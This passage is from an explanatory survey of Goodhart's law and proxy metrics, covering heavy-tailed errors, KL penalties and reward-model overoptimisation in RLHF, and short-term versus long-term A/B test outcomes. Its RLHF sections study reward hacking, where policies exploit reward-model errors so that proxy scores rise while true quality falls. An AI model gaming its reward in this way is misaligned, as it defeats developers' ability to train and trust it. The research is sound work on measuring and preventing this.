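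The reason is a property of power laws. Suppose the density of the error falls as x^(−β). Among items with true value g that pass a high cut-off m, the average score is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which is higher when g is lower. A worse item needs a larger error to pass the cut-off, and the larger the error it needs, the further it overshoots on average. Among the items that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst ones.

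El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from this, that the share of items kept should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for many cases. It would forbid any selection with the proxies in the table above, yet keeping the top tenth brings a large gain even with the heavy-tailed error. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the problem starts only at about the top four-millionth. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy gets better as selection becomes stricter.

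Even so, selection is no worse than choosing at random as long as the error is independent of the true value, because a better item then has at least as good a chance of passing the cut-off as a worse one. Independent errors alone can therefore make a proxy useless but not harmful.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent this

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They fit a *reward model* to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to get high scores from it, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

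The heavy-tailed error from the table shows how. Only about one outcome in five billion has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those is about 1,500. Suppose a policy behaves normally 99% of the time and produces one of these outcomes the other 1%. Its average score rises by 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.17. If it instead produces errors above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, the average score again rises by 15 and the divergence is only 0.0003. With a normal error, the same increase would cost 112.5. The true value hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves as before. (The chi-squared divergence does register the change: it is about 470,000 in the first case and 470 million in the second.)

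These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also score highly, and some of those give good answers. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed level. Once a few extreme answers supply most of the score, a learner with a fixed divergence gains more from making those answers more extreme than from keeping its other answers good.

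*Best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, is safer because it can make a freak answer at most n times as common as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound on the expected score that grows only as a power of log n, for a broad family of tails including some heavy ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and the larger model's scores on the chat texts looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used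 the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This is fairly good evidence that the heavy-tail mechanism was not operating in those two models. It is weaker evidence about the error, which nobody measured directly, and about the more than 10^2000 texts that the search did not cover. Kwa and colleagues also expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, as financial returns already are.

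### When the error depends on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails assume independence, and real errors probably violate it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model can give three answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
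| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the model's ordinary behaviour, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88. But the worst answer has the highest score, so a model that maximises the score will always give that answer. This happens without any extreme values. The proxy's worst error is on an answer that is ordinarily too rare to affect the correlation.

Errors can also spoil selection when they are normal and average zero for every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for items more than one standard deviation from the average but noisy for everything in between. Very high scores then nearly always come from ordinary items. However hard the learner selects, the expected true value settles at a fixed level instead of growing without limit. (They put that level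 at zero, but it works out at one standard deviation, because the best of the ordinary items need slightly less luck.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, compare two kinds of dependence. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal above a high cut-off m is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They prove this for *a* > *b*. The numerator is the covariance between proxy and goal, so hard selection keeps helping if the two were positively correlated at the start. They call this *benign* Goodhart because the goal still rises even though the correlation fades among the top items.

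In their other case, the goal is never negative, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors mostly occur where the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes how quickly the tail of the error thins out. With b = 3, raising the cut-off tenfold reduces the expected goal to a hundredth of its value. A lighter tail makes it fall faster, because a given large error then indicates an even lower true value. A lighter tail has the opposite effect when errors are independent, so a learner needs to know where large errors occur, as well as how heavy the tail is, to judge the danger.

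This kind of dependence can arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation rules for a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The test used to choose a rule overstated the weight of the user's own taste, relative to habit, by a factor of ten. Across 100,000 rules, test scores and true scores correlated at 0.8. The rule with the best test score got 61,099 on the test but had a true score of 986, while the best available rule had a true score of 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as evidence about actual platforms.

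### Goods that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can be perfectly accurate about everything it measures and still cause harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world with L features, all of which people value, but the proxy rises with only some of them. Each feature has a minimum level, and increasing any feature uses up a shared resource such as money, effort or attention.

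They prove that if optimisation converges, it ends with every omitted feature at its lowest level. Otherwise, the learner could reduce an omitted feature, use the freed resource on a measured one and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a recommendation service that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. To put numbers on it, suppose no feature can fall below zero and the service shifts its resources evenly from the omitted pair to the measured pair:

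| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps, because the service was neglecting revenue and engagement. Past the second row, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good.

Minimising the omitted features does not always lower true utility overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need another condition, *compactness*, to prove harm. Compactness means that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. In effect, you cannot keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without utility falling. They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising any proxy that omits a feature eventually pushes true utility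 below any level you name, provided the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low. Suppose true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither can be negative and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Compactness holds. Starting from x = y = 2, optimising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, which raises true utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

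Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that the best achievable states keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then eventually do harm. In the example, Actual Balance fails if the starting point is x = y = 2 but holds if it is x = y = 3, where optimising the proxy lowers utility from 6 to 4.25.

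This version is better because it makes the argument depend on how good things are now in a particular case, and whether they would be worse without the omitted feature. A site with a poor recommendation rule may have little to lose. This version also helps decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. In the example, the best achievable utility is 6.64, which is 2.4 more than the proxy achieves, so measuring the true goal is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than 2.4.

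At the course site, the shared resource might be authors' time. An author with ten hours can spend them on the title and first video or on the later lessons, but only the title and first video affect opening rates. The argument would not apply to an omitted good that needs none of the resources used to raise opening rates.

The theorems also concern the long run and do not establish how soon the harm arrives. Neth therefore considers stopping optimisation when true utility starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. Even this is hard for a learner to know when the true outcome is delayed.

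Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader argument about AI systems that choose among a vast number of possible outcomes. They prove that a fixed proxy is safe for a sufficiently capable system only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The amount grows with the number of acceptable outcomes the designer has to specify, and the designer has to specify many because any particular one will probably be unattainable. They also prove that optimising a proxy with very little information can be better than not optimising at all, if the system's ability to pursue it is limited enough. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. The main weakness of the pessimistic result is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. People and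 reward models both generalise far more than that.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly in 2022. They could not afford enough human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's rankings of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

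The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and smaller falls, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

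Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because harder selection always helps when errors are of that kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the language model moves towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, and so suggest that the errors depend on the true value. The two explanations are compatible, because unfamiliar answers that the proxy overrates may also be bad.

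*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. More recent experiments confirm that the true score can fall while the proxy rises, but the size and timing of the fall vary a lot. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used scores based on written marking criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

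In the legal-reasoning experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true score never rose much. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, while the answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small divergence did not prevent the drop.

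*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recounts a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, as optimisation gets stronger, the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, for instance, is harmless because it still ranks them correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a proxy can do harm even when it gives the best answer the highest score, because a middling score for a bad answer can make training stall near that answer.

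The largest recent measurement concerns the height of the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the gain is at most of the order of

√(min(log M, K))

Their data closely fitted the predicted dependence on M as they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. In practice, the formula means that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. It also means that the peak rises slowly with more data. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

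All these curves describe a fixed proxy, whereas an online learner can update its proxy as true outcomes arrive. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would be worth in reinforcement learning. If developers collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model in k equal stages, the final gold score rises by

β × d × ln k

provided that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next, which they did not test. The extra gain comes from the part of the loss that they attribute to extremal Goodhart, and retraining does nothing about ordinary noise in the proxy. Four stages would add about 1.4βd. At six months a stage, the course site would need two years for that.

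## Whether a correlation across people holds across actions

A learner that relies on a proxy needs to know how the proxy and the true outcome correlate across actions. A company can't work this out from its user records alone. It has to compare many past experiments, and chance variation can distort that comparison enough to make a bad proxy look good.

### Clicks and purchases

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more also tend to buy more, but a change that turns listings into clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. The correlation across people arises because they differ in money, free time and interest, each of which increases both clicking and buying, whereas a change to the website doesn't change their budgets.

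In their model, an action's effect on purchases has two parts:

effect on purchases = β × effect on clicks + bypass effect

Here β is the number of purchases that one extra click causes, and the bypass effect is the action's effect on purchases that doesn't go through clicks. Suppose β is 0.01. A catchier picture brings two more clicks per user, which adds 0.02 purchases, but it also misrepresents the product, which removes 0.05. The net effect is −0.03. Showing the delivery charge earlier loses two clicks per user but prevents enough abandoned baskets to raise purchases by 0.03 overall. Across these two changes, the correlation between the effect on clicks and the effect on purchases is −1, even though each extra click increases purchases and people who click more buy more.

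Over many changes, the covariance of the two effects (their correlation before dividing by the standard deviations) is

β × variance of effects on clicks + covariance of effects on clicks with bypass effects

This formula depends on what the company chooses to test, but not on differences between people's budgets. Clicks may be an excellent proxy for purchases for a team that mostly makes pages load faster, but a poor one for a team that mostly rewrites headlines.

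### A correlation that chance creates

Nobody observes true effects directly. An experiment gives an estimate, which is the true effect plus a *sampling error* that depends on which users happened to land in which group. If the shop's treatment group contains a few too many keen shoppers, the estimates for clicks and purchases will both be too high. Across a set of past experiments, therefore,

Cov(estimated effects) = Cov(true effects) + Cov(sampling errors)

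If each group has n users and C is the covariance of proxy and outcome across users, the last term is 2C/n, because an experiment compares two groups and each group's averages contribute C/n.

Now suppose that no experiment had any effect at all. The estimates would still have a correlation of

(2C/n) / √(2V_P/n × 2V_Y/n) = C / √(V_P V_Y)

where V_P and V_Y are the variances of the proxy and the outcome across users. This is exactly the unit-level correlation. The group size n cancels out, so larger experiments would not remove it, and running more experiments would only measure it more precisely.

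*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) takes data on 14 million people from one advertising trial, splits them at random into 50 parts, and treats each part as a separate experiment. Across the parts, the correlation between the estimated effects on visits and on purchases was 0.42, which Amudala counts as evidence about the proxy. But all 50 parts are random samples from the same trial, so the true effects are the same in each, and the correlation can only come from sampling error.

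When actions do have effects, the estimates mix the two correlations. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulated 1,500 experiments with a correlation of 0.2 between true effects and 0.7 between sampling errors, which had twice the variance of the true effects. The expected correlation between estimates is then

(0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

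If the true correlation were −0.5, the estimates would still have a correlation of +0.3, and a company would choose a proxy that usually moves in the opposite direction from the outcome. Larger experiments do help in this case. With ten times as many users in each, the correlation between the estimates falls from +0.3 to −0.3.

Rare outcomes cause a different problem because their estimates are very noisy. At the course site, the unit-level correlation between opening and finishing cannot be much above 0.15, so the sampling errors in the two estimates are only weakly correlated. Suppose the site's changes typically move opening by 10 percentage points and completion by 0.2 points, with an action-level correlation of 0.6. In experiments with 5,000 users per group, chance alone typically moves the completion estimate by more than 0.2 points, and the correlation between the estimated effects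 would be only about 0.39.

### Subtracting the error or splitting the users

Bibaut and colleagues, most of whom work at Netflix, remove the shared error by subtraction:

1. For each past experiment, estimate the effect on the proxy and on the true outcome.
2. Calculate the variances and covariance of these estimates across experiments.
3. Calculate the same quantities across individual users, and multiply by 2/n to get the part due to sampling error.
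4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2.

Dividing the corrected covariance by the corrected variance of the proxy effects gives a slope, which can be used to predict a new experiment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the proxy. The slope equals β if bypass effects are unrelated to effects on the proxy. With clickbait they are related, so the slope describes only how effects on the proxy and the outcome have varied together in the kinds of changes the company has tested.

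Bibaut and colleagues tried this on 96 comparisons from Netflix. The uncorrected slope was about 50% steeper when they cut each experiment to one million users than when they used 15 million. The true relationship does not depend on the number of users, so shared error must explain the difference. Subtraction reduced the bias in the covariance by about 63%. They measured that bias against the corrected figure from the full experiments, so the result mainly shows that the correction gives similar answers at different sample sizes.

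Tripuraneni and colleagues, at Google, use a model with two layers. The true effects of all the experiments come from one normal distribution, and each experiment's estimates scatter around its true effects by an amount that depends on the experiment's size. They then find the covariance of true effects that best explains all the estimates together. This suits a company whose experiments vary greatly in size. Google's ranged from about one million to 100 million users.

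The company can avoid estimating the sampling error by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. No user is in both halves, so the two sampling errors are independent, and the covariance of the measured effects across experiments is on average the covariance of the true effects. Each estimate is noisier because it uses only half the users, but swapping the halves and averaging the two answers makes fuller use of the data. Bibaut and colleagues also describe a version that loses less data by comparing each user with the average of everyone else in the same experiment, but it takes a lot of computing.

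### How medicine separates the two levels

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with clinical trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed judging a surrogate by two numbers. The *individual-level R²* is the squared correlation between surrogate and true outcome across patients, after allowing for the treatment and the trial. The *trial-level R²* is the squared correlation between the treatment's effects on the two measurements across trials:

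R²_trial = Cov(effect on surrogate, effect on outcome)² / (variance of effects on surrogate × variance of effects on outcome)

A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly.

They applied both measures to 1,194 patients in four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with time until the disease progressed as the surrogate for survival. Four trials are too few to estimate a correlation across trials, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, which gave 50 units in all. The individual-level R² was 0.89 and the trial-level R² was 0.94, so they accepted the surrogate. In a trial for macular degeneration, an eye disease, they tested whether vision after six months could stand in for vision after a year. The individual-level R² was 0.48 and the trial-level R² was 0.69, so they rejected it.

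The figure of 0.94 is less certain than its standard error of 0.017 suggests. It was calculated from estimated effects, and some units had as few as two patients, so shared sampling error could produce much of the correlation. A model that separates true effects from sampling error gave 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098. Such models also need a lot of data. In simulations with little variation between trials, the fitting procedure reached an answer 98% of the time with 50 trials but only 44% with 10.

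A learner choosing between actions needs the trial-level value. Buyse and colleagues require both values to be close to 1, which would be the wrong standard for a rare outcome. At the course site, the individual-level R² could not exceed about 0.02 (the square of 0.15), however well the effects on opening predicted the effects on finishing. Buyse and colleagues' formulas also assume normally distributed measurements, so a yes-or-no outcome would need a different version.

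Medical statisticians later added the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true outcome. If effects average zero across trials, the relationship between them is known exactly and the new trial is very large, the threshold is

1.96 × √((1 − R²_trial) / R²_trial)

in standard deviations of the usual effect on the surrogate. That works out at 0.5 for an R² of 0.94 and 1.3 for an R² of 0.69. With the course site's action-level correlation of 0.6, R² is 0.36 and the threshold is 2.6 standard deviations. A change would have to raise opening by 26 percentage points before the site could be confident that it also raised completion.

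### Why a better estimate can give a worse ranking

Companies often have dozens of candidate proxies and want to pick the best. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) questioned whether removing shared error helps them do so. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, had 69 candidate proxies for profit and 262 experiments, typically with over two million customers per group.

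An example with two candidates explains the doubt:

| | Covariance of true effects | Covariance of sampling errors | Observed covariance, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A is the better proxy, and without correction it leads B by 0.8. Subtracting the sampling errors gives the right values, 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, but reduces the lead to 0.2. The observed covariances also vary by chance because they come from a limited number of experiments, and the subtraction doesn't reduce that variation. If chance typically moves the difference between A and B by 0.8, the uncorrected comparison picks A about 84% of the time and the corrected one about 60%. The corrected comparison would need 16 times as many experiments to reach 84%.

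Correction hurts here because the better proxy also has the larger shared error. If B's shared error were 1.4 instead, its observed covariance would rise to 2.2, above A's. More experiments would then make the uncorrected comparison more likely to choose B, while the corrected comparison would still become more likely to choose A. The decision to correct therefore depends partly on whether proxies that track the outcome closely across people also track it closely across actions.

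Provenzano ranked 69 candidate proxies at Zalando in two ways. One ranking used true agreement, measured by splitting each experiment's customers in half, and the other used the correlation of sampling errors. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). This is weaker evidence than 69 separate candidates would provide, because 55 of them are combinations of the other 14. Among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval that included zero.

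Provenzano then simulated experiments with the same statistical properties as Zalando's, so that the correct ranking was known. The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the right order, which would be 50% by guessing. It also gives the results when Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation itself.

| Method | Shared error as at Zalando | No shared error |
|---|---|---|
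| Corrects only for noise in the proxy | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| No correction | 81.7% | 60.2% |
| Removes part of the shared error | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| Removes all of it, then calculates Netflix's slope | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| Removes all of it, then rescales by the spread of proxy effects | 64.3% | 63.2% |

Provenzano gave the corrections the exact error values, so bad estimates did not cause their failure. Removing the shared error entirely discarded information that happened to be useful. Ranking the candidates by shared error alone, without any estimated effects, put 79.3% of pairs in the right order.

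A related method estimated the action-level correlation with a bias of only 0.006, compared with −0.187 for the uncorrected method. But it ordered only 72% of pairs correctly, ten percentage points fewer than the uncorrected method. This can happen because random error in each candidate's score can reverse their order, while a bias that affects every candidate equally leaves it unchanged.

In the test on real experiments, Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the experiments, then checked how much profit decisions based on each proxy would have brought in the other half. The correlation between rank and profit was 0.25 without correction and 0.12 with full removal and rescaling. The order of the methods closely matched the simulation's, but no single difference between methods was statistically significant, so the test is inconclusive.

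Correction should help when a company has many experiments and measures the true outcome well. At Zalando, only about 10% of the variation in estimated profit effects came from real effects. At that level, Netflix's slope never did better than the uncorrected method in simulations of up to 1,000 experiments. When real effects made up 60% of the variation, it did better with 262 experiments, and at 95% it did better with 50. These thresholds are uncertain, because in a second version of the simulation the slope did better only at 95%. A few Zalando experiments with unusually large effects also dominated the comparison, so for a typical candidate the full set was equivalent to about ten equally influential experiments.

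Provenzano's result gives good reason not to assume that full correction improves a choice among proxies. It comes from one company, whose true outcome is profit during the experiment and the following four weeks, so it does not cover outcomes that take many months. It also concerns only how the candidate proxies rank. The podcast recommender, the blending rule and the penalty for departing from known behaviour all depend on the size of a correlation, and an inflated value would make each of them rely too heavily on the proxy. A company could reasonably use a lightly corrected ranking to choose its proxy and a corrected estimate to decide how much weight to give it.

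### What each yardstick can hide

Even a correct action-level correlation leaves out the noise in the proxy itself. A company acts on the estimated effect, so Tripuraneni and colleagues judge a proxy by the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = action-level correlation / √(1 + error variance of the proxy / variance of its true effects)

A precise proxy can be more useful than a noisier one that is better aligned with the true outcome, especially in small experiments. In 307 experiments on a recommendation system, the best single proxy had a quality of 0.26, and a weighted combination of three reached 0.30.

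To see what a quality of 0.30 means in practice, suppose true effects are normally distributed with mean zero, and the company launches every change with a positive estimate. The estimate and the true effect then have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, according to Tripuraneni and colleagues. Under the same assumptions, the expected gain in the true outcome is proportional to quality, by a formula in Chou's work on blending.

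| Quality | Signs agree | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 90% |

A proxy with a quality of 0.6 gets the sign wrong on three changes in ten, but choosing by it still yields 60% of the benefit of perfect knowledge, because the mistakes are mostly on changes that have little effect on the true outcome. For the same reason, a proxy can be useful over hundreds of decisions even if the effect on it seldom reaches the surrogate threshold effect in any one of them.

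The correlation between effects on clicks and effects on purchases does not depend on the average of either. Suppose every change raises clicks and lowers purchases, but the changes that raise clicks most lower purchases least. The correlation is then positive, even though using clicks as the proxy gives the wrong direction for the effect on purchases every time.

Sign agreement would reveal that failure, but it can be high for a useless proxy if nearly all changes are good. Amudala also simulated 30 experiments using data from a video service, and found that decisions based on early viewing sessions were right 97% of the time. Those decisions were to launch all 30 changes, and the long-term effect was positive in 29 of them, so launching everything without looking at the data would have done just as well.

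*Precision* and *recall* separate two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of launches based on the proxy that the true outcome would also justify, and recall is the share of justified launches that the proxy leads to. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a made-up table of 554 experiments, where "positive" and "negative" mean statistically significant effects:

| | Outcome negative | Outcome unclear | Outcome positive |
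|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy negative | 20 | 90 | 5 |
| Proxy unclear | 10 | 300 | 8 |
| Proxy positive | 2 | 85 | 34 |

When both effects are significant, their signs agree in 89% of cases (54 of 61). Recall is also fairly good, at 72% (34 of 47). But precision is only 28% (34 of 121), because the outcome is unclear for 85 of the changes that the company would launch. Some of those 85 probably help and others do nothing or harm, but the table doesn't show which. It also counts tiny and huge gains equally.

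Some platforms judged their surrogate indices by precision and recall, and told Sigerson and colleagues that the indices worked well. Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies have too few long experiments to check this reliably. For example, if a company checked 20 launches and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

Of these measures, the true reward earned by acting on the proxy is closest to what an online learner needs, because regret is the difference between this reward and the best available. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) take all the changes that a decision rule would launch and add up their effects on the true outcome. Using 123 past experiments at Netflix, they estimated that a new rule would raise this total by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

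Shared error can inflate the measured reward too. If the same users determine both the decision and its measured result, a treatment group that does well by chance makes the change look worth launching and the launch look successful. With no true effects, a rule that launches whenever the proxy is significantly positive would appear to gain 2.34 times the correlation of the sampling errors, measured in standard errors of the outcome. For the median candidate at Zalando, this false gain was 0.83 standard errors. It fell to almost nothing when Provenzano used half of the customers for the decision and the other half for the result. Chou and colleagues also separate the two, using cross-validation to reduce this bias.

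The definition of reward also matters. Provenzano uses the average gain per launch, whereas Chou and colleagues use the total. A rule that launches two changes worth 5 units each has a higher average gain than one that launches 20 changes worth 1 unit each, but half the total gain.

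## How often short-term gains become long-term losses

Companies that keep some experiments running for months can check how often an early gain becomes a later loss. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most of the specialists did not think such reversals were common. The specialists also agreed that reversals are overrepresented in the published literature because they are more interesting to read about.

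The public evidence mostly suggests that short-term gains rarely become long-term losses. In 2012, researchers at Microsoft reported that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Google's researchers found that the short-term effect usually has the same direction as the long-term effect. Its size is less reliable. When Pinterest introduced badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users, so a one-week test may badly understate that effect.

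The participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more likely:

- **Content quality.** The platform changes how much its ranking depends on the quality or relevance of what it shows.
- **Aggressive monetisation.** A game earns more from its players at first, then loses revenue as they leave.
- **Pricing.** The time between a booking and the stay can distort a short experiment, as Airbnb has found.

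Suppose a new pricing rule charges more for nights that are months away and less as the date approaches. A short experiment records the drop in early bookings caused by the higher price, but ends before the same nights sell at the lower price. It could therefore show a loss even if the rule increases revenue over the whole season. This reversal can happen without anyone's opinion of the service changing.

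### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

For a more systematic check, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, took 1,098 treatment groups from 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms. They measured each treatment's effect on a daily outcome averaged over 63 days, then tested whether the first 14 days would have led to the same decision. Their index used only early values of the outcome itself:

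predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is a user's value on the first day, Y₂ the value on the second, and so on. The researchers estimated the coefficients either from data on the same users before the experiment or from a similar experiment.

If Netflix had launched every treatment with a significantly positive effect, using the index would have led to the same decision as using the full data about 95% of the time. The index's precision was 79% and its recall 65%. None of the treatments that Netflix would have launched using the index had a significantly negative effect over the 63 days.

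Together, the 95% accuracy, the precision and the recall imply that only about 105 of the 1,098 treatments deserved a launch by the 63-day standard. Launching nothing would therefore have been the right decision for about 90% of the treatments, which makes the 95% less impressive. The same figures imply that the index would have launched about 86 treatments, of which 68 deserved it and 18 had unclear effects.

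The absence of harmful launches is better evidence, but there were only 86 launches. Even if they were all independent, the true rate of significant harm could be as high as about 3%. It could be even higher because treatments in the same experiment share a control group.

The design also makes reversals hard to see, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change adds one unit of viewing a day for 14 days, then reduces viewing by a quarter of a unit a day for the remaining 49. The total is 14 − 12.25 = +1.75, so the change counts as a long-term gain even though it has reduced viewing for the last seven weeks. Because the proxy was an early measurement of the outcome, the study provides little evidence about proxies that measure something different, such as opening a course when the outcome is finishing it.

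Zhang and colleagues make a good case for using the index anyway. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to get the same total gain, but shortening each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This assumes the extra experiments would test equally good ideas.

### Reversals on large platforms

Most of the known reversals took longer than 63 days. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users got a ranking formula with fewer terms for content quality. The most important terms were those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items, according to an internal document from 2019. After two years, they were less active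 than other users.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe the opposite change at YouTube, which began to rank sensational, tabloid-like videos lower. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but by the third month they were watching more than a comparison group.

Facebook also tried sending some users only the few notifications it predicted they would value most. Its analysts reported, in a post that *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes, that these users' activity fell at first and slowly recovered. After a year, they were using Facebook more than users who got the usual notifications.

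The best-documented case is a Bing experiment that ran for 47 days in early 2011. Researchers gave half of 2.2 million users worse search results by using an older ranking algorithm. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, found that these users made more visits per day than the control group for the first three days. Their visits then declined, and the difference became significant after almost two weeks.

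| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook uses fewer quality terms | Items seen up 0.4% after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time higher after 3 months |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Usage down | Usage higher after 1 year |
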